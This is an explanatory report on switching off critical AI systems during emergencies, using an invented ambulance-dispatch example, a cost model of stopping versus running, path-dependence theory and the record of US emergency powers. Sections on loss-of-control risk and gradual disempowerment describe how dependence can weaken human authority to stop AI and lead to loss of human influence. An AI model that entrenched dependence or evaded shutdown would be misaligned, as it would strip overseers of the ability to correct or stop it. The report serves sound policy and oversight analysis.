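# How emergencies keep critical AI systems running: emergency powers, dependence and the authority to shut down

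## What it means to switch off a critical AI system, and what an emergency changes

Decommissioning an AI system means permanently taking it out of service and either ending its tasks or moving them elsewhere. Companies routinely do this with ordinary software, but it is harder with a critical system, one whose loss would quickly endanger lives, essential services or defence. If a war, a pandemic or another emergency begins before the planned shutdown date, the law may no longer let the operator stop the system, or the service may no longer be able to run without it. An emergency can also give a government the power to shut down a system that it previously had no authority to stop.

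An invented example illustrates the distinctions. A city's ambulance service uses an AI system that reads dispatchers' notes, ranks calls by urgency, picks the ambulance to send and moves idle ambulances towards the districts where it predicts the next calls. A vendor runs the underlying model in its own data centre, and the city pays for access. Dispatchers previously did the same job with a map, a radio and printed priority rules.

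This example is probably somewhat ahead of common practice. Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, a figure that counts centres merely interested in AI along with those using it daily. The 740 emergency-communications professionals who answered the survey thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. But the example is not far-fetched, since Seattle's fire department began using AI on live 911 medical calls in 2023, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026).

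### Pausing, going back, replacing and ending

Suppose the city discovers that its scheduler ranks calls from people with strong accents as less urgent than they are. The mildest response is suspension, in which the city stops the system for a time and expects, or at least allows for, its return. EMS1 reported that experts called for this in Seattle until the city completes a public evaluation of the technology. A 2019 memo had warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and the fire department had not dealt with the warning.

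Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model or to an earlier way of working. Restoring last month's version may take minutes if the vendor still hosts it, but this leaves the AI in control and doesn't help if the old version has the same flaw. Returning to manual methods, such as using a map and radio, removes the flaw but requires people who still have the skills.

The city could also decommission the model and replace it with another vendor's. This would fix a fault specific to the first vendor, but dispatchers would see little change and the ambulance service would still depend on AI as much as before. The new model would also have to pass its own tests and connect to the same phones, vehicles and hospital records before the switch.

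Full decommissioning ends the arrangement, but not all of its effects. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that withdrawal is more than a technical shutdown, because altered workflows, distorted records and lost skills remain in the organisation. The evidence from the two cases is uneven. For Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows what happened to recruiters' habits afterwards. The Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm is much better documented. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The inquiry's report led the cabinet to resign in January 2021, and government reports from that year showed that compensation had reached fewer than half of the recognised victims. This is evidence of unrepaired harm, but it does not show that officials had forgotten how to do the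 work themselves.

Parties other than the city can also switch the system off. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how the company that hosts a model can slow a customer's access, suspend the customer, retire a model version after notice, or close the whole platform. The ambulance service may therefore lose its scheduler without choosing to. A public authority may also be able to issue a stop order, a binding instruction to suspend or shut down the system. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer that has published its model's weights (the numerical parameters anyone needs to run a copy) cannot in effect decommission what others build on them. The city could still shut down its own copy in that case.

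### Being able to stop it and being able to live without it

Lawmakers tend to define critical systems by the harm that losing them would cause. The US statutory definition on govinfo covers physical and virtual systems whose incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses, including AI that classifies emergency calls or dispatches ambulances, and safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

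High-risk and critical are different properties, however. Criticality concerns the harm that follows when a system gives no answer. The same EU list includes credit scoring and the marking of exams, where a bad output can ruin somebody's prospects but a week without output would only be a nuisance. The ambulance scheduler is a hard case because it is both high-risk and critical. The accent problem is a reason to stop it today, but emergency calls are still coming in.

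How hard it is to switch off a critical AI system depends on what else could do its work. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a framework for British financial firms, sorts AI systems by criticality and substitutability. A system is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider within acceptable time and effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a slower or non-AI method within tolerable limits, and "irreducible" if nothing else could do the work. Shelby points out that a system can go from degradable to irreducible without any change to its software. In one example, a bank replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old rules. In another, a firm's AI assistant answers customers' questions, with a staffed call centre as backup, and every cut to the call centre makes the assistant harder to remove. These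 examples are stylised, and Shelby gives no count of how many firms are in that position.

Somebody at the ambulance service can cut the connection to the vendor in under a minute, so the service has the technical ability to stop the system. It has the practical ability only if enough people in the room can immediately take over and send the right ambulance to each address.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, distinguishes a switch, which is a piece of engineering, from stopping, which is an institutional practice. Stopping requires someone with the authority to do it, evidence that justifies using that authority, and someone whose knowledge counts in the decision. Perez tested the idea on about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, the analysis found no stop. Where a stop had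 been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents that act on their own. The 80% figure may overstate how often systems go unstopped, because a collection of harms tends to leave out cases in which somebody stopped a system before it hurt anyone.

The two abilities conflict under a design rule in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which says that a deployment must not create technical or operational dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency appears, the operator must restore the ability to shut down before the AI takes any further safety-relevant action. This is sound advice for a new system, but an ambulance service that has already lost its manual method cannot survive the pause that the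 second part of the rule requires. The rule therefore has to be applied early, while the dispatchers still know how to do the job themselves.

### What a usable rollback plan contains

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers the fullest general guidance in its voluntary playbook for managing AI risk. The playbook's *Manage* chapter covers removing a system temporarily or permanently, and its *Govern* chapter covers decommissioning policy. Together with the work on critical services, these chapters suggest five things the ambulance service would need before it has to switch the system off.

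- A trigger, measurable and agreed in advance. Uptime is a poor one. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model goes on answering promptly while its answers get worse and every monitor shows a healthy service. The city would do better to have experienced dispatchers re-rank a sample of calls each day, and to suspend the scheduler if it under-ranks more than a set share of the life-threatening ones.
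- A person with authority to act on it. That means the duty manager at three in the morning, without a council vote. NIST suggests asking whether whoever receives a complaint about an AI system can modify, limit or stop it.
- A fallback: the people, tools and procedures that can do the work without the AI. It need not match the AI's speed. It has to deliver a minimum service, the reduced level that must continue while the system is off, which here might mean an ambulance for every life-threatening call and a long wait for everyone else.
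- Staff who have practised. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if nobody staffs or exercises it, whatever the register claims. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, likewise recommends exercises in degraded mode, along with inventories of what depends on AI. For the city that could be one night shift a month on map and radio.
- Conditions for return to service. NIST recommends preserving the records, finding the root cause and setting criteria for redeployment. Without them a suspension tends to end when people get tired of it.

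The plan must also cover services outside the dispatch room that depend on the scheduler. If the city's hospitals use its predicted arrival times to plan their beds, switching it off degrades their service too, and their managers may never have heard of the plan. NIST lists such upstream and downstream dependencies among the things a decommissioning policy should address.

The trigger for an emergency response is probably the weakest part of current practice, at least for the gravest failures. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of human control over an AI should trigger one.

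### What an emergency changes

A declared emergency is a legal status that gives a government powers it does not normally have. *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues, 2020), written during the Covid-19 pandemic by five members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, sets out the usual principles. The status is temporary, responds to a fundamental threat to the country, and is justified only where ordinary powers are not enough. The measures must be necessary and proportionate, and must end when the emergency does. Many countries enforce this last requirement with a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. For example, Spain's "state of alarm" lapses after fifteen days unless the lower house of parliament agrees to extend it.

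Governments can also respond to a crisis without declaring an emergency, often because ordinary public-health law already gives them wide powers. In spring 2020, all 28 states in a later Venice Commission study took emergency measures, but only 14 declared an emergency, according to Agence Europe's *Venice Commission assesses measures taken by EU Member States*. Counting only formal declarations would therefore miss about half of the cases.

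Suppose the city has decided to decommission its scheduler on 30 June because of the accent problem, and a severe influenza pandemic begins in April. The scheduler can stay in use after 30 June in two ways.

An emergency can keep the system running through legal measures. The health ministry may order the vendor to keep supplying the service. A regulator may grant an emergency exemption, which lets the system run without the checks it would normally have to pass, including the bias audit it was about to fail. Or the council may move the shutdown date to December.

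The other channel is practical and doesn't require an official to sign anything. Calls double, a third of the dispatchers are ill, and the manager cancels the map-and-radio drills because she cannot spare anyone for a night. The printed priority rules go out of date as hospitals open temporary wards. By June the city is free to switch the scheduler off, but people would die if it did. This is crisis dependence, meaning reliance that forms or deepens during a crisis and makes stopping harmful. How that harm compares with the harm of leaving a faulty system running is a separate calculation.

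The two channels need separating because a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. A sunset clause can end the ministry's order on a fixed day, but it doesn't train dispatchers, and a city with an excellent fallback may still be ordered to run a system it distrusts. The channels also reinforce each other. Officials cite the shortage of dispatchers as grounds for extending the exemption, and the extension removes the pressure to train any. If that continues after the pandemic, the result is a ratchet, in which powers or systems grow in a crisis and shrink only partly afterwards. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that a state's temporary dominance can become permanent authority unless something forces a reversion, and proposes sunset clauses that automatically terminate emergency AI systems. An automatic end date could realistically shut down the ambulance scheduler only if the fallback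 still worked on that date. Otherwise the council would rightly renew the scheduler's use.

The same kinds of power can switch a system off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited. In the terms used above, this was a suspension with a condition for return, though the condition took shape only after the stop. The order was an export-control measure that invoked national security. The government has not published it or stated its legal basis, so it is unclear whether it counts as an emergency power in the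 strict sense. It also came only three days after Fable 5's public release, too soon for an essential service to have come to depend on that model. The case shows that a government can force a fast stop, but it is little evidence about stopping a system that people already need.

There is little direct evidence on that harder case, because capable AI has only recently entered critical services and few operators have tried to remove it during a crisis. Most of the evidence is therefore by analogy, drawn from how emergency powers have ended or failed to end, power plants that governments kept open past their closing dates, and the software that health authorities built for Covid-19. More direct evidence comes from the US military's removal of Claude in 2026, outages and sudden withdrawals that tested whether people could still do the work, and the legal texts that determine who may order a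 stop.

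## Theory: why a crisis makes stopping harder, and when it makes it easier

An operator deciding whether to stop a risky AI system has to weigh the harm it might do if it keeps running against the service people would lose if it stopped. A crisis changes both sides of that comparison, often by different amounts. The small model below illustrates this with invented numbers. None of the theorists it draws on proposed it in this form.

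### The arithmetic of a daily decision

Suppose an AI system schedules the power stations on a regional grid, and engineers with older software could do part of the job without it. Let *v* be the daily value of the service, *f* the share of it that this fallback can supply, *p* the chance of a serious failure on any one day, and *L* the loss if one happens. Running the system costs *pL* a day on average. Stopping it costs the part of the service that the fallback cannot supply. Leaving aside the one-off cost of changing over, stopping pays when

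*pL* > (1 − *f*)*v*

The fallback must therefore reach a break-even level, *f\**, before stopping is worthwhile:

*f\** = 1 − *pL*/*v*

Suppose *p* is 0.0001, which comes to about a 3.6% chance of failure over a year, and *L* is $5 billion. The expected loss from running the system is then $0.5 million a day.

| | Before the crisis | During the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily value of the service, *v* | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million |
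| Share the fallback can supply, *f* | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Daily cost of stopping, (1 − *f*)*v* | $0.2 million | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Expected daily loss from running, *pL* | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Fallback needed, *f\** | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| Does stopping pay? | Yes | No | No |

The AI is equally dangerous throughout this example. Before the crisis, stopping it saves $0.3 million a day. During the crisis, hospitals and pumping stations need the power more and some of the engineers are ill, so stopping costs $0.7 million a day more than it saves. Afterwards, demand returns to normal and a 50% fallback would again be enough to make stopping worthwhile. But the engineers haven't scheduled the grid themselves for months, so *f* has fallen to 0.4 and stopping still costs more than it saves.

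During the crisis, the rise in *v* increases the cost of stopping more than the staff shortage does. With *v* at $3 million and *f* still at 0.8, stopping would cost $0.6 million a day, which is enough to fail the test. The staff shortage alone would raise the cost only to $0.4 million a day. After the crisis, disuse alone keeps the system running. This is a small-scale version of the ratchet that the economic historian Robert Higgs described in the growth of government.

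Changing over also has a one-time cost for overtime, new connections and contract penalties. If that cost is $10 million, the pre-crisis saving covers it in about 33 days. An operator who expects to need the AI again within a month would reasonably keep it running, even though stopping it would save money each day. In the other two periods, there is no saving to cover the cost.

However, retraining could end the trap after the crisis. If it brought *f* back to 0.8, stopping would again save $0.3 million a day, and a year of those savings would cover the changeover and almost $100 million of retraining. An operator might well pay for that if it looks a year ahead, but never if it compares only today's costs.

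### Why a neglected fallback stays neglected

Economists call this kind of trap path dependence, meaning that early events shape a later outcome that people might not choose if they were starting afresh. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies, A and B, competing for users who arrive in random order. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. On arrival, each user adopts the technology that benefits them most at that point and keeps it. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them, for instance because makers learn from experience.

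Suppose a user prefers B by an amount worth 10, and each earlier adoption adds 1 to a technology's payoff. That user will still choose A once A is more than 10 adoptions ahead. Users who already prefer A will choose it too, so from then on its lead can only grow. Until one technology gets that far ahead, the lead changes at random. Nobody can predict which technology will win, and the winner may not be the better one.

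In Arthur's model, a technology gains its decisive run of adopters by chance. A crisis could produce that run much faster, because many operators need the same kind of help in the same month. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that suited the conditions when people adopted it and remained in use after those conditions changed, because users and supporting equipment had adapted to it. A system bought for a pandemic fits that description well.

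In this model, small incentives fail once the market has tipped, so the timing of policy matters a great deal. In the grid example, a modest grant for drills that raised *f* from 0.4 to 0.45 would not change the outcome, because the threshold is 0.5. Before the crisis, the same grant could have helped keep the fallback above the threshold. Arthur left open how much of the actual economy behaves like the model. The result also weakens if the gains from wider adoption level off, since both technologies can then survive.

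*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) applied the idea to the typewriter keyboard. The QWERTY layout emerged in the 1870s from attempts to stop the typebars jamming. By the 1890s better machines had removed that reason, but typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY. David identified three conditions that kept the layout in place: typists' skills had to match their machines, each layout became cheaper to use as it spread, and training was hard to undo. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

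Few employers wanted to pay for retraining either, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David reports that in a US Navy experiment in the 1940s, the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

If the same asymmetry holds for AI, the vendor may be easier to replace than the staff. An operator can often switch to another company's model, but engineers who can schedule a grid without any model take much longer to replace, and a firm under pressure has little reason to pay for skills it hopes never to use.

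The keyboard story is disputed. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) found that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient answers to the needs of their users and the technical problems of their time. Similarly, an AI system may stay in use after a crisis because its operator is unable to stop using it or because it is good at the job, and we can't tell which from its continued use alone.

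In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore favoured making decisions that people could easily correct later, rather than relying on better forecasts.

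A crisis makes the dilemma worse by shortening the early stage. An operator who would have spent two years running the AI alongside the engineers may instead hand over the whole grid in six weeks, and so come to depend on the AI before there is enough evidence to judge it.

### Why a promise to stop may not hold

A government that foresees all this could announce a shutdown date and rule out extensions, but breaking that promise may be the sensible choice when the date arrives. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The classic analysis is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) describes time inconsistency as a fundamental problem in many policy decisions, including those on tax rates and monetary policy.

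One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it says it will not pay for dams and levees. But people can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best policy. So they build, and the government protects the houses. This happens without anyone being foolish or dishonest. The best initial plan takes account of how a later policy affects what people do beforehand. A government that chooses again later ignores that effect because the houses are already there.

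Once a neglected fallback is too weak to replace the AI, refusing to extend the AI's use would cause blackouts. An operator who expects this has little reason to pay for drills, and one who wants to keep the AI can even secure an extension by neglecting the fallback.

Holding everyone to the original date also costs money. In the model, stopping during the crisis costs $0.7 million a day more than running, or $63 million over a 90-day crisis. If staying off the AI kept the engineers in practice and brought *f* back to 0.8 afterwards, the saving of $0.3 million a day would take another 210 days to recover that money. The expense could be worthwhile if the system would otherwise run for years, but not if a safer replacement were due in three months. A government might also fall during 90 days of power cuts, before the savings began.

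A rule can set different responses to different circumstances in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes this kind of rule from one that prescribes the same action in all circumstances. For example, a regulator could let the AI run during a declared emergency but require the operator to keep drilling its engineers on the fallback. Neglecting the fallback does the lasting damage, so if the rule protects it, the regulator could postpone the shutdown without making the next extension inevitable. This works only if someone enforces the drills even when staff are scarce.

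### What an idle fallback is worth

The economics of irreversible decisions suggests that managers undervalue an unused fallback when they see it as waste, as they often do. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of a natural area that nobody could later restore. If people may learn more about the area's value, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can still choose whether to develop it once they know more. This benefit exists even for someone who does not dislike risk and cares only about average outcomes.

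The grid model can show its size. Suppose an inquiry after the crisis is equally likely to find that engineers have fixed the AI's fault, so that *pL* is zero, or that the fault remains and *pL* is still $0.5 million a day.

With *f* at 0.8, the operator can wait for the inquiry's finding, then run the AI if the fault has gone and stop it if not, at an average cost of $0.1 million a day. With *f* at 0.4, stopping always costs more than running, so the operator runs the AI whatever the finding, at an average cost of $0.25 million a day. The working fallback is therefore worth $0.15 million a day, even though there is a 50% chance that nobody will use it.

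If the operator had to decide once and for all before the inquiry reported, the fallback would be worth only $0.05 million a day, because it would allow a stop costing $0.2 million in place of a run costing $0.25 million. The other $0.1 million comes from being able to learn the inquiry's findings before making a final decision. A calculation that used a single average risk would leave out this $0.1 million.

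The same reasoning counts against hasty decommissioning. If the operator deletes the AI, ends the contract and dismisses the people who maintained it, and the inquiry then clears the system, the operator has lost a useful system. Where doubt remains and both options can still be kept open, suspension has an advantage over permanent removal. Keeping a suspended system ready takes resources, however, and also makes it easier to bring back under pressure.

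### Authority that remains on paper

The ambulance service could disconnect from the scheduler in under a minute and still be unable to do without it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about legal power in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they write that dependence can "weaken effective control without removing formal authority". They don't think dependence must have this effect, because a working fallback makes stopping easier.

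They list six things that the power to intervene depends on. People must be able to locate the dangerous process, observe what it does, find someone with effective authority, and isolate the parts involved. The other two are how far important functions depend on the system (roughly *v* in the grid model) and how much independent fallback capacity exists (roughly *f*). A legal audit would look mainly at authority, so it could pass an operator who fell short on the other five.

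Independence matters because a second copy of the same AI protects against a broken server but not against a flaw in the model. Extra copies can also make a dangerous process harder to interrupt. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how common or serious these problems are. They present an argument about mechanisms, which still has to be tested against evidence from real operators.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI. As the need for people falls, so does their influence, even if nobody plans a takeover.

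Elections and oversight boards may continue while politicians rely on AI to advise them on legislation and even to tell them what the law is. Anyone reviewing the AI's decisions may need more AI to do it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

One of their mechanisms, "anticipatory disinvestment", applies directly to shutdown. When people expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill before the AI can fully do the work. Young engineers may avoid a speciality that seems to have no future, and employers may stop training them. In the grid model, *f* would then fall in normal times as well, and the operator would enter a crisis with an already weak fallback.

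Extending the argument from one grid to a whole civilisation is a large step. A grid operator with a poor fallback can still hire retired engineers, borrow staff from a neighbour or pay for training. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires these remedies to fail in many sectors at once, and they support that mainly with theory and historical parallels, such as oil-rich states that depend less on their citizens' taxes and so respond less to their citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war or pandemic might speed up adoption, but it might also interrupt that progress by cutting off chips or power or by reducing public tolerance. The narrower claim about stopping a critical system doesn't depend on which of these happens, because it requires only one operator who cannot do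 without one system.

### The case that a crisis makes stopping possible

Although the arguments so far treat a crisis as an obstacle, it may be the only opportunity to agree on international rules for AI, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House. The paper is not about shutting down a particular system, but its reasoning is relevant to that too.

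In normal times, they argue, almost everyone with the power to restrain AI has a reason not to. The United States and China each want an advantage over the other, smaller powers want access to the technology, companies want returns on vast investments, and regulators lack the staff and information to challenge them. More summits will not change these incentives, but a sudden and highly visible disaster might. It concentrates harm that had seemed abstract, holds public attention, and changes what leaders expect to happen to them if they do nothing. Fewer people also hold authority for a time, so officials can bypass those who would normally block them.

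In two past cases, governments acted on a danger only after a failure, although experts had understood it for years. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital.

The paper's most relevant example is a smaller one, the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017. It encrypted files at more than a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in Britain's National Health Service. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not arrived early enough. They were delivering critical care, but they chose to switch off during the emergency because leaving the computers on might have meant losing access to their files for good.

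Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to help most when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers, experts have established authority, and institutions already exist to carry out decisions. Covid-19 had the scale and urgency but lacked most of these conditions. Governments argued over the virus's origin, expertise became partisan, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. The pandemic produced few lasting international arrangements. Even under favourable conditions, the chance to act passes as attention moves on, so they want governments to prepare draft agreements, emergency powers with defined triggers, and shutdown mechanisms beforehand. They call the whole approach "explicitly second-best", since agreement before a disaster would be better.

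This argument is strong, and it exposes a weakness in the grid example, which held *p* and *L* constant. A visible failure could suddenly change officials' estimate of *p*. If they raised it from one in 10,000 to one in 4,000, the expected loss from running would rise to $1.25 million a day. Stopping at the height of the crisis would cost less, at $1.2 million, even with a weakened fallback.

But a government with the power to act in a crisis may use it to keep a system running rather than to stop it. In 2008 governments and central banks used extraordinary powers to keep critical institutions running with emergency funds, guarantees and bailouts, and stricter rules came later. A government facing a failure in an AI system that runs hospitals or power grids might well do the same. We also can't estimate from the case studies how often crises help, because Wilkinson and colleagues chose the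 three to illustrate different kinds of response, which is a reasonable way to find mechanisms.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

Whether a crisis makes stopping harder or easier depends largely on its cause. A pandemic makes the grid AI more valuable without revealing anything new about its faults. It raises *v*, lowers *f* and leaves *p* unchanged. A disaster that the AI causes mostly raises the estimate of *p* and gives people a reason to switch it off. So the two arguments are largely about different events, and both could be right. The difficult case is a mixture, such as an AI that makes a serious error during a war while the army or the hospitals still rely on it.

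The effect of the crisis on *L* matters almost as much. The model assumes that a failure costs $5 billion whether or not there is an emergency. That probably understates the damage in an emergency, because a blackout during a pandemic would also cut power to crowded hospitals. If *L* tripled along with *v*, the expected loss from running would be $1.5 million a day. The required fallback would stay at 50%, so with 60% available, stopping would still be the better choice. An outside crisis therefore makes stopping harder only if the value of the service rises faster than the damage from a failure, or if the fallback collapses. Operators could estimate these changes in advance for their own systems.

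The 60% figure for the fallback may err in the other direction. If *v* triples because there is three times as much work, a team that could handle 80% of the normal load can handle only about 27% of the new one. The 60% figure makes sense only if *v* rises mostly because each unit of service becomes more valuable. For an ambulance service overwhelmed by calls, the situation could be much worse than the table suggests.

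The model also adds up everyone's losses as if one person bore them all. Before the crisis, stopping costs $0.2 million a day and avoids an expected loss of $0.5 million. An operator who expects to pay less than 40% of the damage from a failure will keep the system running, even though stopping is better for society. Caps on liability, insurance or the hope of a government rescue could easily bring the operator's share below that. The costs of stopping can also fall on others. An official who orders a shutdown may be blamed for every delayed ambulance, while the harm a biased system does to some people is hidden in average figures. This pushes officials to leave the system on, unless a scandal has already drawn attention to its victims.

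Finally, people will disagree about *p*, and experience may not settle the matter soon. At one failure in 10,000 days, a system has a 96% chance of getting through a year without one. At five times that rate, one in 2,000, the chance is still 83%, so a year without a failure does little to show which estimate is right. Yet at one in 2,000 the expected loss is $2.5 million a day and the operator should stop even in the crisis, while at one in 50,000 it is $0.1 million a day and the operator should not have stopped even before the crisis. The vendor and the regulator could each hold one of these views in good faith. Whether the system keeps running then depends on whose estimate has legal force and who must prove the other wrong during the emergency.

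## The record of emergency powers: which ones ended

Emergency powers are a good historical test of the ratchet because governments usually have to announce, date and renew them in public. The United States has one of the fullest records. Many of its emergencies have ended, nearly always because a president chose to end them. Emergencies have been hardest to end when other policies had come to depend on them.

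### How an American emergency begins and ends

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out a procedure and grants almost no powers. The president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), the proclamation has no legal effect unless the president names the laws that he or his officials will use.

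Those other laws contain the actual powers. There are more than a hundred of them, and *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, a newsletter article from The Preamble, lists garbage disposal at sea among the subjects they cover. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets them freeze property and forbid transactions when a threat comes largely from abroad. Nearly 100 emergency provisions have no meaningful condition except the declaration itself, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026).

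An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Renewal requires no vote and very little justification. In November 2026, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended the emergency that President Carter declared during the hostage crisis of 1979 into its 48th year, on the grounds that relations with Iran had not returned to normal and the two countries were still carrying out agreements dated January 1981.

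The Act also requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. Originally, Congress could end an emergency by a simple majority in both chambers, without the president's approval. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress could not overturn executive decisions in this way. Congress then amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president who wants to keep an emergency needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators, or 146 of the 435 representatives. Diamond calls the two-thirds requirement "effectively insurmountable".

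In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the border to pay for a wall. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, describes the declaration as a way around Congress, which had repeatedly refused him the money. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the attempt to override the veto failed. President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, and Trump declared it again on the first day of his second term.

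Congress has ended one emergency, for Covid-19, through a resolution that Biden signed in April 2023. He had already announced that the emergency would end in May, so the resolution ended it only about a month early.

### The emergency that nobody had ended

The 1976 Act grew out of an inquiry by a special Senate committee led by Frank Church and Charles Mathias. The committee showed, in its report of November 1973 (Senate Report 93-549) and a history published the next year, that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since 9 March 1933 and that at least 470 significant emergency statutes had no time limit (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2024). Four declarations were still in force. Roosevelt had made one for the banking crisis of 1933, Truman one for the Korean War in 1950, and Nixon two, for a postal strike in 1970 and a balance-of-payments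 problem in 1971.

Presidents were still using old emergency declarations, often for purposes unrelated to the original crisis. Kennedy relied on the 1933 banking emergency to control gold. In 1968 Johnson used the Korean War emergency to limit American companies' investment abroad, after Britain devalued the pound.

Congress could not end all the emergencies at once, because trade sanctions and parts of international monetary policy legally depended on them. The 1976 Act therefore gave two years' notice, until September 1978, and exempted the powers that came from the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 wartime law. A House subcommittee spent more than a year preparing reports on that law, including a legislative history of nearly 700 pages. Congress then confined the 1917 law to wartime, passed IEEPA as a narrower replacement, and let existing uses of the 1917 law continue.

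This is the closest parallel in emergency law to properly decommissioning a critical system. Congress identified what depended on the old powers, gave notice and built a replacement before removing them. But it did so after the Vietnam War and Watergate, when many members wanted to restrain the presidency and no new crisis required the old powers.

Even so, some of the restrictions remained after their legal basis ended. Truman's sanctions on North Korea continued under the exemption for existing uses. When President George W. Bush ended that legal basis in 2008, he declared a new emergency to keep some of the restrictions, and Trump renewed that emergency in June 2026.

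### How many are in force, and how old they are

Published totals disagree, so counting the declarations one by one is safer. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, with the latest action on each. In the table, an emergency counts as in force if a president declared or renewed it in the preceding year.

| Declared in | Number declared | In force in June 2026 | Ended | Unclear |
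|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1980s | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 1990s | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000s | 17 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 2010s | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 2020s | 28 | 17 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 91 | 47 | 38 | 6 |

The unclear cases include the three February 2025 emergencies behind tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, which the list shows as neither renewed nor ended. Since June, the administration has ended the Hong Kong and Ethiopia emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026). In August, it declared a new one about risky equipment in the electricity grid. That leaves about 46 emergencies clearly in force, or a little over 50 counting all the unclear ones.

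Half of the 47 emergencies in force in June were more than 11 years old, and 12 were at least 20 years old. But all of the emergencies declared in the 1980s have ended, and so have three-quarters of those declared in the 1990s. Presidents ended 32 of the 38 that are no longer in force, Congress ended one, and five lapsed because nobody renewed them.

Some of these endings changed little. President Clinton's 1994 emergency on weapons of mass destruction replaced two earlier ones on weapons proliferation. In 2021, Biden ended an emergency aimed at the International Criminal Court, and in 2025 Trump declared another.

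Most of the long-lasting emergencies are also sanctions programmes. The Brennan Center marks only three of the 47 as not involving IEEPA, although the border and energy emergencies of January 2025 are not about sanctions either. Officials have used the energy emergency to stop coal plants from closing. Casey and colleagues counted 46 IEEPA emergencies in force in September 2025, up from 39 in January 2024, and found that they often last nearly a decade.

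A sanctions emergency is a poor model for an emergency involving an AI system that people depend on. It keeps accounts frozen and names on a list, much of the burden falls on foreigners, and ending it can look like a concession to a hostile government. Sanctions emergencies may last a long time only because they are easy to renew.

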